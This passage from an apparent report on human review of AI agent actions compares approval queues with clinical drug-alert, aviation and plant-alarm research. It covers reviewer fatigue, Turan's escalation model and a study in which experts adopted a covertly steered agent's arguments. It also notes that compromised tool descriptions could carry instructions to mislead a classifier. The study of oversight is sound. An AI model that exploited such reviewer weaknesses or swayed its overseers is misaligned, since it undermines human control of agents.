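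These cases show that routine notices can bury important ones, but not how much this adds to the miss rate, because investigators look into days when something went wrong, not days when a clinician handled 200 notifications and missed nothing.

The way people work through an inbox suggests how an item could get lost. *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care* describes interviews with 11 clinicians and observations of their work. Six said they did not prioritize messages within the ordinary sections of the inbox, largely because they lacked time. They had to deal with every message eventually, so they worked through the list in order. With this method, an urgent item waits longer when more items are ahead of it.

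An approval queue has some protection that a clinical inbox lacks, because an unanswered permission prompt only holds up the agent, while a disease progresses even if nobody reads the abnormal result. If a reviewer of the example queue works from top to bottom and stops after 150 of the 200 items, five decision items remain unanswered on average. The agent stalls on those five, but none of the targets among them gets through.

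Burying decisions among notices becomes dangerous when the reviewer returns to a backlog and rushes through it, approves the remaining items as a batch, or uses a system that treats no response as approval. The clinician who overlooked the stool test was processing several results together. A queue that allows bulk approval makes the same mistake easy, especially if the reviewer selects the whole list to clear the notices.

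### When most alerts need no action

The positive predictive value of an alert is the share of alerts that turn out to be real. If the system in the example queue plays the same sound for all 200 items, only 20 of the sounds mean that a decision is waiting, so the positive predictive value is 10%. For a listener interested only in targets, it is 1%.

The psychologist James Bliss found that many people respond to alarms in proportion to their reliability. When a quarter of the alarms are real, they answer about a quarter of all alarms. This is a poor strategy if nothing distinguishes the real alarms from the others. The table compares it with answering every alert and answering none, for 100 alerts of which 10 are real.

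| Response | Real alerts missed | Needless responses | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every alert | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Answer 10 at random | 9 | 9 | 18 | 900 |
| Ignore every alert | 10 | 0 | 10 | 990 |

Each needless response counts as a loss of 1 in every comparison. Ignoring every alarm gives the smallest total loss when a miss is no worse than a needless response, and answering every alarm does when a miss is much worse. Answering alarms at a rate that matches their reliability never gives the smallest loss. When misses are very harmful, a person who answers 10% of the alarms from a system that is right 10% of the time loses nearly as much as someone who has switched it off.

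Override rates are high in prescribing systems, where clinicians have received low-value alerts for years. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 69 articles on systems that warn a prescriber when a patient may be allergic to a drug. Prescribers overrode 81% of the about 158,000 alerts in the largest set it describes. At two academic medical centers, the override rate rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

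Légat and colleagues link the overrides to the alerts' low predictive value. Many systems warn about every drug in a related class, and many records list ordinary side effects as allergies. Prescribers were more likely to accept an alert if they rarely saw it, or if it named the exact drug in the patient's record. They often had sound reasons for overriding an alert, such as the patient having taken the drug before without trouble. The only study in the review that examined outcomes found that overriding alerts did not often lead to harm. A high override rate may therefore mean that prescribers are correctly dismissing bad alerts, just as a high approval rate may mean that reviewers are correctly approving harmless actions.

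The greater danger is that people who come to distrust one kind of alert will also distrust others. Légat and colleagues write that fatigue from one type may reduce responses to other types, but they don't measure this. Agent systems could create the same problem with notices. A message about a successful login is harmless in a log, but it becomes a false alarm when it uses the same sound or pop-up as a request for a decision. The first effect would be slower answers, since a permission prompt waits until the reviewer responds. Carelessness after opening the prompt is a separate problem, which Bliss's finding doesn't directly predict.

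### What a reviewer may lose without notices

Some notices contain information the reviewer will need for a later decision. In the auditor scenario used by Hossain and colleagues, the request to send the file looked harmless because the warning sign was in an earlier step. In a mixed queue, that step would probably have appeared as a routine notice. A reviewer who never saw it would have little reason to refuse the request.

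Volunteers in that experiment approved fewer unsafe actions when the screen added the exact arguments, the user's instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps. They also answered questions about the situation more accurately, scoring 77% compared with 57% with the short description. But they took longer with the fuller screen and rated the work as more demanding (44 out of 100, compared with 27).

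The log doesn't account for the whole improvement. The exact arguments alone had produced about half of it, and the log and the user's instructions were then added at the same time. The log also recorded the current task and appeared next to the decision. A notice from forty items earlier in the queue is less useful because the reviewer has to remember it and recognize that it matters now.

People also don't necessarily use an agent's history well when they have it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. When participants reviewed a long list of the agent's steps with summaries in between, they missed small but important errors. Tests of other designs found that attention to the steps gave people useful context but could also justify relying on the agent too much. A new interface that stated the task's requirements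 and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate.

Notices can also prompt people to look further. In the study of physicians' audit logs, 28% of alerts that only gave information (125 of 445) led the physician to open the patient's record immediately. Alerts that recommended a test or a change of medication did so more often (47% and 55%). Removing all the information-only alerts would have saved reading time, but it would also have removed those 125 prompts to check the record. The study did not measure the value of those prompts.

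For a reviewer of agent actions, a notice may be the only sign that an earlier approval was a mistake. If someone approves a command to "clean up old branches" and then reads that the agent has deleted 14 branches from the shared server, there may still be time to restore them. A notice may also be the only sign of a mistake when a standing rule allowed the action without a prompt. Without these notices, the reviewer would have a shorter queue but would know less about what the agent had done.

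## Does sorting items by type or severity help?

An operator can keep the notices but separate them from the decisions. Queue typing sorts items by what the reviewer has to do or by how severe the items' effects are. Finished tasks might go to one list and staged deletions to another, or a deletion might get a red border that a file rename doesn't. The largest body of evidence on this comes from hospitals, where software warns doctors about drug interactions.

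### Drug alerts in three tiers

In *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (2009), Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same list of interactions. One hospital's software blocked the most dangerous combinations outright. It interrupted doctors for the middle tier, but they could override the alert by giving a reason. It showed the mildest as a line of text that needed no response. The other hospital interrupted doctors for all three tiers and let them override any alert.

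| Severity of the interaction | Alerts accepted, tiered hospital | Alerts accepted, untiered hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderate | 29% | 10% |

The 100% does not show that doctors paid attention, because the software gave them no way to refuse. The middle row is more informative, since doctors at both hospitals could override those alerts.

The researchers compared only one hospital of each kind, and counting many alerts can't rule out other differences between the two, such as in their patients, their doctors' habits or the help that pharmacists gave. Results from other places that used the tiered design suggest that such differences can be large. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) reported that doctors in primary care practices of the same Boston hospital network overrode 60.2% of middle-tier alerts and so accepted about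 40%. *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006), on an earlier project in outpatient practices, put acceptance at just under half. Acceptance under the tiered design therefore varied by up to 20 percentage points between settings, about as much as the 19-point difference between the two hospitals.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of the severity grades from the effects of other changes that came with them. Doctors at the tiered hospital were interrupted less often because the mildest alerts no longer stopped them, and that alone might have made them more patient with the remaining alerts.

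### A hospital that weakened its tiers

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston later made the opposite change when it replaced its own records software with a commercial system in May 2015. The new system still had three tiers, but they differed only in color, icon and label. Every alert interrupted the doctor, who could override any of them without giving a reason. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) compared the six months before the change with the six months after. Acceptance fell from 100% to 8.4% in the top tier and from 29.3% to 7.5% in the middle tier.

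The commercial system used a different list of interactions, which included more trivial ones. But acceptance also fell for the same drug pairs, from 27% to 8% for the six most common middle-tier pairs combined. Doctors also overrode 84% of the alerts for five pairs that the old system had always blocked.

Part of the fall in the middle tier's acceptance rate comes from the larger number of alerts. For those six drug pairs, alerts more than doubled, from 2,541 to 5,685, while the number that doctors accepted fell by about a third, from 682 to 463. Wright and colleagues could not explain why the same pairs set off so many more alerts. If many were repeats for the same patient, doctors would have had good reason to dismiss them.

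Several other things changed on the same day. The old software showed an alert as soon as the doctor chose a drug, while the new one saved the alerts until the doctor signed the orders, after most of the work was done. It then showed them together, and the doctor could override them all with one click. Wright and colleagues think these differences in workflow, and above all the weaker tiers, explain most of the fall. They base this partly on the 2009 figures, which they describe as a change within one system. Those figures came from two hospitals, so they support the explanation less than a before-and-after result would.

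In March 2016 the hospital stopped showing the lowest tier unless a doctor asked for it. This halved the interaction alerts, but acceptance rose only from 9.1% to 12.7% in the top tier and from 6.9% to 9.2% in the middle. Doctors still saw many other warnings, such as those about doses and allergies, so the total number of alerts fell by only a fifth, from about 35 to 28 per 100 orders.

A medical center in Baltimore removed its middle tier with a similar result. According to *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019), acceptance of interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. Doctors may not have changed their behavior, because the first figure covered both severe and intermediate alerts and the second covered only severe ones. The same rise would have appeared if doctors had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones. Acceptance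 of duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%, so the shorter queue did not make doctors more receptive to the remaining alerts.

### Grades that change what a reviewer must do

A grade seems to matter most when it changes what the person has to do. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, analyzed a year of flagged prescriptions at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. Doctors could carry on after a "reminder", had to revise the prescription or give a reason after a "warning", and had to revise it after a "mandatory" alert. The hospital stopped 0.99% of prescriptions with a reminder, 54.2% of those with a warning and 96.9% of those with a mandatory alert.

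The hospital presumably assigned clearer errors to the higher levels, so the differences between levels don't measure the effect of the requirements alone. Still, more than 52,000 reminders led to only 517 stopped prescriptions. Color and wording alone may have even less effect at the higher levels. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes an outpatient study in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than milder ones.

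These acceptance rates are not hit rates, since overriding an alert can be the right decision. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. A hard stop gets full compliance even when the alert is wrong. The equivalent in an approval queue is a "deny" rule, which blocks every action it matches, including harmless ones.

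### Warnings, cautions and advisories

Aircraft designers grade alerts by how soon the crew must act. Under US rules for large airliners, a warning requires the crew to notice and respond immediately. A caution requires them to notice immediately but respond later. An advisory requires them to notice and may call for a later response. Warnings are red and cautions are amber or yellow, while advisories may be any color except red or green. Warnings and cautions must also reach the crew through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. The rules limit the use of red, amber and yellow for anything else in the cockpit, which protects their meaning.

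An approval queue could apply that restriction by never giving a login notice the sound or color of a permission prompt. But most staged actions are better sorted by how much harm they would do if they went ahead, or by how likely they are to be mistakes, than by urgency. An engine fire gets worse while the crew reads about it, whereas a staged deletion does nothing until it is approved.

In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested alarms that show how likely a signal is. People steered a marker on a screen while also checking sets of numbers for a signal. An automated monitor indicated the likelihood by color or synthetic speech. The alarms helped people divide their attention between the two tasks and did not necessarily add to their load.

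Later experiments had mixed results. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) found that people did better at both tasks with graded alarms than with alarms that were only on or off, and best when they could also check the underlying data. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots watch for conflicts with other aircraft, and found no benefit from three alert levels over two. In that experiment, the extra level may have given the pilots little useful information.

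Grading alerts by how likely they are to be real can help people catch more of the real ones. If 10 of 100 identical alerts are real, people who respond in proportion to reliability will answer about 10 and catch, on average, only one real alert. Now suppose the system can mark a group of 12 alerts that contains 8 of the 10 real ones. The same people would answer two-thirds of the marked alerts and about 2% of the others. They would catch about five real alerts instead of one, and respond needlessly about five times instead of nine. They would almost always miss the two real alerts among the other 88.

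### What a severity grade can improve

A severity grade helps in another way, by letting the reviewer be stricter where a mistake would be most harmful. It doesn't indicate whether an action is a mistake.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 decision items in fifty days of the example queue are irreversible and 800 are reversible, and 10% of each kind are targets. Missing an irreversible target is nine times as bad as a false alarm, while missing a reversible one and a false alarm are equally bad. The table compares two ideal reviewers with a d′ of 2, one who can't tell the two kinds apart and one who sees a correct label.

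| | No label | Labeled by reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible targets missed (of 20) | 7 | 3 |
| Reversible targets missed (of 80) | 28 | 43 |
| Harmless actions refused (of 900) | 47 | 41 |
| Total cost | 139 | 113 |

The label cuts the total cost by almost a fifth, even though the reviewer misses more targets overall, 46 instead of 35. Severity grades work partly by letting reviewers read lower-grade items less carefully. An operator who looked only at the overall miss rate would conclude that the label had failed.

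The benefit of sorting depends on correct labels and on reviewers becoming stricter in response. Doctors in a Korean hospital's emergency department adjusted only moderately to how ill their patients were. They overrode 57% of drug alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill, according to Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020) in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*.

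### Typed inboxes for agents

Some agent products already sort items by what they need from a person. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, introduced its Agent Inbox in 2025 with three kinds of item. A "notify" item gives the user information and needs no response, a "question" item is one where the agent asks for information it needs to continue, and a "review" item presents an action for approval. In this report's terms, "notify" items are routine notices and "review" items are decision items. The reviewer can accept an action, edit it, reply in words or ignore it, depending on what the developer allows.

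Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for building AI applications, has offered developers two forms of human validation. With user confirmation, the agent describes the action and the person answers yes or no. With return of control, the agent passes the proposed action to the developer's own application, where a person can change it before it runs. The person can correct an amount or a recipient, for example, without rejecting the whole action.

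Both designs sort items by the kind of response they need, and neither ranks decisions by potential harm, so a review item may be a calendar invitation or a bank transfer. Nobody appears to have published miss rates for either design, so the case for them rests on indirect evidence about mixed queues. Users respond differently to different types of item. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, though plans may deserve rejection more often.

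Newer designs let users set rules in advance. Yan cites a 2026 analysis by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that users often had to choose between approving actions repeatedly and relying on automated review they couldn't inspect. Many of the proposed rules refer to technical units, such as tools and their arguments. Yan instead tested rules written in plain language, in the only experiment so far to measure what happens when people sort an agent's actions by their consequences.

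### Rules that say "ask"

In Yan's study, 113 people who did not work in the software industry each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of email, an airport trip and an evening of follow-up. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's goals and 7 went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget or posting publicly that the user was away.

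One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model had decided beforehand which actions needed a person's approval. It let eight necessary actions run and sent the other ten actions to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five actions had none of these consequences and ran without a prompt.

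| | Every action approved separately | Model reviews first | Rules by consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts that were overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| All overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules removed about four prompts in ten but blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than separate approval, after adjustment (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between the rules group and the model-review group was not reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The 13-second saving over separate approval could also be due to chance. Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment ended, but among the first 94 participants the gap between rules and separate approval was larger, at 25 points.

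Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the rules mostly postponed the decision. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, 15 ran under an "allow" rule and a person approved the other 133 at the prompt. A firm rule would often have done no harm. Every action that read private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of them without affecting the task. Only 10 of 35 participants chose it, but they could not have known in advance that the task didn't need those actions.

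The actions removed by the rules can't easily explain the rule writers' higher approval rate. The 35 rule writers had seven actions each, or 245 in total, and their "allow" and "never" rules settled 46 of these in advance. If they had been asked about all 245 and approved 40%, like the people who answered every prompt, they would have approved 99. Even if they would have refused all 46, those 99 approvals would be only 50% of the remaining 199 prompts, well below the 67% they approved.

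Writing the rules may have made people more lenient. Someone who has just set up a policy may feel protected by it, or may take a prompt as a sign that the policy is working. Participants in all three groups said they felt in control, with no reliable difference between groups. Before the task, Yan had asked everyone how they would want overreach actions handled. Participants who wrote "ask" rules went on to approve 24 of 56 overreach actions for which they had answered "never".

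These results also suggest that concentrating bad actions is not enough to make reviewers catch them. Overreach made up 39% of the prompts in the first group and 70% in the second, yet the second group approved slightly more of it. However, these percentages are far higher than in a realistic queue, and ten prompts give people little chance to learn how common bad actions are. The experiment also took only about 11 minutes, and nobody's money or data was at risk.

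Some participants may have liked the extra help. Nearly all participants approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which Yan counted as overreach because the task did not request it. Excluding that call, approval was 32% in the first group and 61% among the rule writers, so the gap doesn't depend on it.

Yan suggests narrower rules, such as always allowing messages to one recipient while still asking about new ones. The system could propose these rules when it detects a pattern in a user's answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, collected 205 people's choices about sharing data and built a model that predicted such choices with 85.1% accuracy. But a model that learns from past approvals will also learn from the careless ones. A model trained on the approvals of Yan's rule writers would have learned to approve most of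 the overreach.

Yan also suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, which would go ahead unless the user cancels in time. The Shanghai hospital had a similar rule for disputed prescriptions, which went ahead if a pharmacist did not respond within 30 seconds. Pharmacists ran out of time in 295 of 1,384 reviews, and doctors issued 221 of those prescriptions. The safety of a countdown therefore depends on how well the system judges which actions are reversible.

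### Wrong labels and crowded top tiers

A wrong label can do more harm than no label, because it puts an item that needs attention where people look least. Separately from the main experiment, Yan tested how well a language model sorted tools into categories by their names, descriptions and input formats, using 120 tools labeled by three people for comparison. In a simulation of "never" rules, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to the blocked category and stopped 4% of those that did not. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses from 14% to 11% but raised unnecessary prompts from 4% to 7%. When the model classified ten difficult tools repeatedly, it gave five of them inconsistent action labels.

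If a classifier put 14 of the 100 targets in the example queue on a list that nobody reads, a reviewer who would have caught 50 in the unsorted queue would need to catch 58% of the remaining 86 to catch as many. Yan deliberately chose many ambiguous tools, so errors might be less common with ordinary tools.

Experts don't provide a fixed standard either. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* compared drug databases on the same 130 prescriptions. One database rated 45% of the interactions it found as major, and another rated only 5.5% as major. People also disagree about which agent actions are risky, so an operator who buys a ready-made set of grades adopts someone else's threshold.

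Severity ratings may drift upward because the people who assign them have more to fear from underrating a danger than from overrating it. Everyone can see the mistake when a disaster follows a mild rating, but a needlessly severe one takes only a little attention from each person who reads it. Parke, Santiago and colleagues (2015), in *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels*, describe an expert panel that reviewed a medical center's 201 most frequent interaction alerts and lowered the severity of 99 of them.

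When the top severity tier fills with false alarms, people treat it like the other tiers. At a large teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" alerts, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. One combination of blood thinners caused half of the alerts. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, so most of the alerts probably should not have been labeled "very severe".

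Lower-tier alerts can still get a response. In the Korean emergency department, alerts appeared as messages within the order form without interrupting the doctor, and doctors changed their orders in response to 36% of them. The Shanghai reminders also let doctors carry on, but led them to stop a prescription 1% of the time. The Korean messages appeared while the doctor was still entering the drug or dose, when a correction took little effort, and two-thirds of them concerned doses. The equivalent in an approval queue would be a note beside the relevant part of a command, shown before the reviewer answers, instead of a notice in another list.

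### Effects and descriptions

Labels are least reliable when the agent under review writes them. The agent that was asked to "cancel my job" tried to delete a job that could have belonged to someone else. It had matched the names and treated the job as the user's, so it would probably have labeled the action as canceling the user's job. That label would have repeated the mistake the reviewer was supposed to catch. A program that looked up the job's owner could have labeled the action "affects another user" without relying on the agent's description.

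Tool descriptions, which are written by the tools' developers, have a similar weakness. Yan notes that a compromised tool could use a misleading name to hide what it does, or include instructions meant to influence the classifier. The 14% error rate came from ordinary descriptions and does not cover such attacks.

Hossain and colleagues' experiment also supports showing the effects of an action, since volunteers approved the fewest unsafe actions when the screen was arranged around consequences. But that screen also showed more information than the ordinary prompt, so the result can't be attributed entirely to the focus on effects.

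Sorting by effect also has limits. A tool that runs shell commands can list a folder or wipe a disk, so the system has to examine each command. Even then, a command such as `python3 setup.py` gives little indication of what the file will do. Reversibility also depends on circumstances outside the command. For example, a deleted branch is easy to restore if a colleague has a copy, but may otherwise be lost permanently.

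More importantly, an action's effect doesn't determine whether it is overreach. Three of Yan's four categories contained both necessary actions and overreach. Paying for the airport ride and paying for a lounge pass have the same kind of effect, but the user asked for only one of them. An effect label can show the reviewer where to be careful, but the reviewer still has to compare the action with the request.

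### Experts who followed the agent

People may also follow the agent when they know that a decision is theirs. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal analysis to estimate what an advisory program had done for a fictional farming cooperative, and to recommend whether to expand or end it. The specialists worked with Claude Code for about an hour and had to make four choices, each with two defensible answers. One choice, as Turner (2026) explains in *AI advice and expert judgment*, was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost.

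For each choice, the researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favor and told it to make the best honest case for that option. Participants did not know this. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The same rate would result if they followed the agent on 72% of choices and tossed a coin on the rest. The agent's preference also made participants 53 percentage points more likely to switch from a side they had already taken.

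Both options were defensible, so an analyst who accepted a good argument for one made no mistake, and the 86% is not a miss rate. It matches the share of testers who approved a dangerous command only by coincidence. The effect on the final recommendation was also less certain, at 17 points (p = 0.069). The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial.

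Even so, these were experts making a handful of choices in their own field, so the usual excuses for inattention, such as having hundreds of prompts to clear, don't apply. The agent's preference still determined most of their choices. Sorting items by type can get a decision to the right person and mark it clearly, but if the item includes the agent's argument for approval, the reviewer may simply adopt it.

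Requiring a written reason, as the middle tier of drug alerts did, may not reveal when this has happened. When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. An auditor reading those justifications would have seen sensible reasons from a qualified person, with little sign that they came from the agent.

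## How many decisions can one reviewer take?

A volume limit caps how many items a reviewer receives in a given time, so it reduces the number of decisions they face, which sorting the queue does not do. Nobody appears to have measured what the limit should be for AI agents, but chemical plants and refineries have had numerical targets for alarms since 1999, when the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) published its guide EEMUA 191.

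### Alarm targets for plant operators

The International Society of Automation (ISA) adopted similar figures in its standard ISA-18.2, issued in 2009 and updated in 2016. The table combines the ISA figures with those from the third edition of the EEMUA guide, as given in IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021). (A fourth edition followed in 2024, according to Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024).)

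| Measure, per operator console | Target | Sub-optimal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | About 2 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | Up to 10 | 11 to 20 | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Up to 2.5% | More than 2.5% |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Many plants have missed the target for average alarm rate. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes a study of 37 consoles, which averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation.

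One alarm every ten minutes is 48 in an eight-hour day. The example queue delivers 200 items in that time, or about four every ten minutes, which would count as poor. Its 20 decision items alone would easily meet the target. The 180 notices should not be alarms under these standards. ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) defines an alarm as a sign of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021), a presentation by an engineering company, gives "pump stopped" as an example of a normal event that should not trigger an alarm.

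### The Milford Haven explosion

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, writes in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that staff had faced a barrage of alarms for five hours. In its official report on the accident, HSE found that two operators received 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion. If they shared the alarms equally, each had about 137, or one every 4.7 seconds, which is nearly 13 times the rate at which an alarm flood begins.

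A valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, and liquid backed up until it overfilled a drum in the flare system, which burns off waste gas. The drum's outlet pipe then broke. The operators missed the buildup, and warnings of it were lost among the other alarms. A shorter alarm list might have helped them see the warnings, but the false valve reading would still have misled anyone who relied on it, and the displays gave no good overview of the process.

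### What supports the targets?

VanCamp writes in *Alarm Management By the Numbers* that the targets rest largely on what companies on the standards committees had found practical, and that validating them will take more research on human performance. VanCamp worked for Emerson, which sells control systems, and was a voting member of the ISA-18.2 committee.

EEMUA 191 also drew heavily on a survey of chemical and power plants for the Health and Safety Executive, which Bransby and Jenkinson (1998) summarized in *Alarming performance*. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, traces how a score from that survey came to be presented with fewer caveats. The score measured how useful operators found their alarms, and the survey report called its weights "fairly arbitrary". The first edition of EEMUA 191 suggested a target of less than 2.0, with a warning that this came from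 experience rather than theory. The third edition kept the target without the warning.

Researchers at Louisiana State University later tested the alarm rates with a pipeline simulator. Uhack (2010), in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room*, reports that 39 volunteers' response times did not differ at one, two, five and ten alarms in ten minutes, but the volunteers did much worse at 20. In a journal article of the same title on the experiment, Harvey, Uhack and Bégat (2015) recommend at most one alarm a minute, ten times the target for normal operation.

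The volunteers were students who worked in ten-minute sessions, so the team then tested refinery operators and pipeline controllers for an hour at a time. The professionals averaged 19 seconds per alarm when 15 arrived every ten minutes, and almost 26 seconds when 30 did. At the higher rate an alarm arrives every 20 seconds, so a backlog was unavoidable. The professionals kept up with high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less time on the low-priority ones. Chemical Processing calls the published targets conservative on this evidence, but notes that the participants had no other work to do. Real operators also have to monitor the plant, talk to colleagues and keep records.

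Reducing alarms may also help a plant run better. ABB reports that a gas plant in Egypt went from 400 alarms per ten minutes to 8, while its shutdowns fell from 25 a year to 6. ABB sells this kind of redesign and gives no comparison plant, so other changes may explain part of the improvement. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, however, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues argue that efforts to reduce alarms have achieved less than their designers expected, apparently because fewer alarms also mean less information for the operator.

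### Why an approval is different from an alarm

The case for one alarm every ten minutes assumes that an operator needs that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant recover. A reviewer doesn't normally wait to see the effects of an approved command, so by this reasoning they could handle more than one approval every ten minutes.

Other differences suggest the opposite. HSE says that every alarm should have a defined response. An operator who sees that a tank is too full should already know what to do. A staged action has no response set in advance. The reviewer has to read the command, recall the request and work out whether the two match before deciding whether to approve it. An alarm is also supposed to mean that something is wrong, while most staged actions are fine.

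Falling behind also has different consequences. The tank keeps filling while the operator deals with other alarms, but a staged action waits. A reviewer's limit therefore depends less on how many prompts they can answer than on how many they can judge well. A programmer can click "Yes" 30 times in ten minutes and keep up with the queue without judging each prompt well.

The IChemE Safety Centre warns that its benchmarks suit large plants with a central control room, and that other industries need to calibrate their own.

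### A limit based on reading time

A simple alternative is to divide the reviewer's available time by the time each decision takes. If a careful decision takes three minutes, the 20 decision items in the example queue take an hour a day. A reviewer who did nothing else for eight hours could make 160 such decisions.

The three-minute figure is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers typically decided in well under a minute.

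| Time per decision | Decisions in one hour | Unsafe actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| 16.3 seconds (short description) | 220 | 55% |
| 38.6 seconds (instructions and log added) | 93 | 32.5% |
| 3 minutes (assumed) | 20 | Not measured |

An operator who set the limit at 220 an hour because people can work that fast would also accept the miss rate that came with that pace. The volunteers in the second row did better partly because their screen showed more information, so slowing down alone might not have helped those in the first row. Nobody knows how much three minutes would have helped. Three minutes might be long enough to look up who owns a computing job, but a reviewer facing `python3 setup.py` may need half an hour to read the file and the code it calls.

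Dividing time by reading speed also leaves out tiredness, habituation, interruptions and the effect of seeing few targets. And it assumes that reviewers use all the time they have. A programmer with three minutes for each prompt may still spend five seconds on it and go back to other work.

### A model of a reviewer who gets tired

Turan's simulated reviewer brings tiredness into the calculation. The chance that this reviewer catches a dangerous action at the nth review is

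r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews before reliability begins to fall. With C = 25, r is down to 0.5 by the 50th review and 0.2 by the 65th. If dangerous actions are spread evenly through the queue, this reviewer catches 87% of them in a queue of 50 and 56% in a queue of 100.

Turan combined this reviewer with a program that scored each of 125 actions for risk from 0 to 100. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and a language model scored the rest. Actions at or above a threshold went to the reviewer ("escalation"), and the others ran without review. A high threshold lets dangerous actions through, but a low one tires the reviewer. The table shows, for each of three reviewer capacities, the threshold that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

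| Capacity (C) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the reviewer has a capacity of 25, the best policy sends them 80 of the 125 actions. About 35 of the 83 dangerous actions then get through, compared with about 47 when the reviewer sees all 125.

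The result follows from the curve, which Turan assumed rather than measured. If reliability stayed constant, reviewing more actions could only help, so the best policy would be to escalate everything. A different slope or capacity would give a different optimum. Plant engineers have made similar assumptions for years. According to Atkinson, their safety calculations often assume, without any real justification, that an operator fails to respond properly one time in ten.

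The refusal rate among Anthropic's testers fell from 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more prompts. Reliability falls by a similar proportion in Turan's model with C = 25, to between a fifth and a half of its starting value after 50 reviews. The comparison is rough, because part of the testers' fall may reflect differences between those who reached 50 prompts and those who stopped earlier, and because Turan's reviewer starts at 100% while the testers started at 17%.

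The optimum also depends on the order of the actions, because in the model an extra review makes only later reviews less reliable. If the reviewer saw the actions in order of risk score, starting with the highest, lowering the threshold would only add actions to the end of the queue. Each added dangerous action would have at least a 20% chance of being caught, compared with none if it ran without review, so escalating everything would be at least as good as any other policy.

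So the damage in the model comes from harmless actions that the reviewer sees before dangerous ones. If the reviewer works through a list, the operator could avoid some of that damage by putting the riskiest actions first, without reducing the number of items. Sorting is harder when an agent sends prompts one at a time and can't continue until it gets an answer.

The set of actions was also unusual, because Turan chose many hard cases. Two-thirds of the actions, 83 in all, count as dangerous, but Turan labeled only 31 of these as actions to block. The other 52, such as deploying software to a test environment, needed a person's approval, and a careful reviewer might have approved many of them. In the simulation, a tired reviewer who approved one still counted as having missed a danger.

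### Disagreement about what needs review

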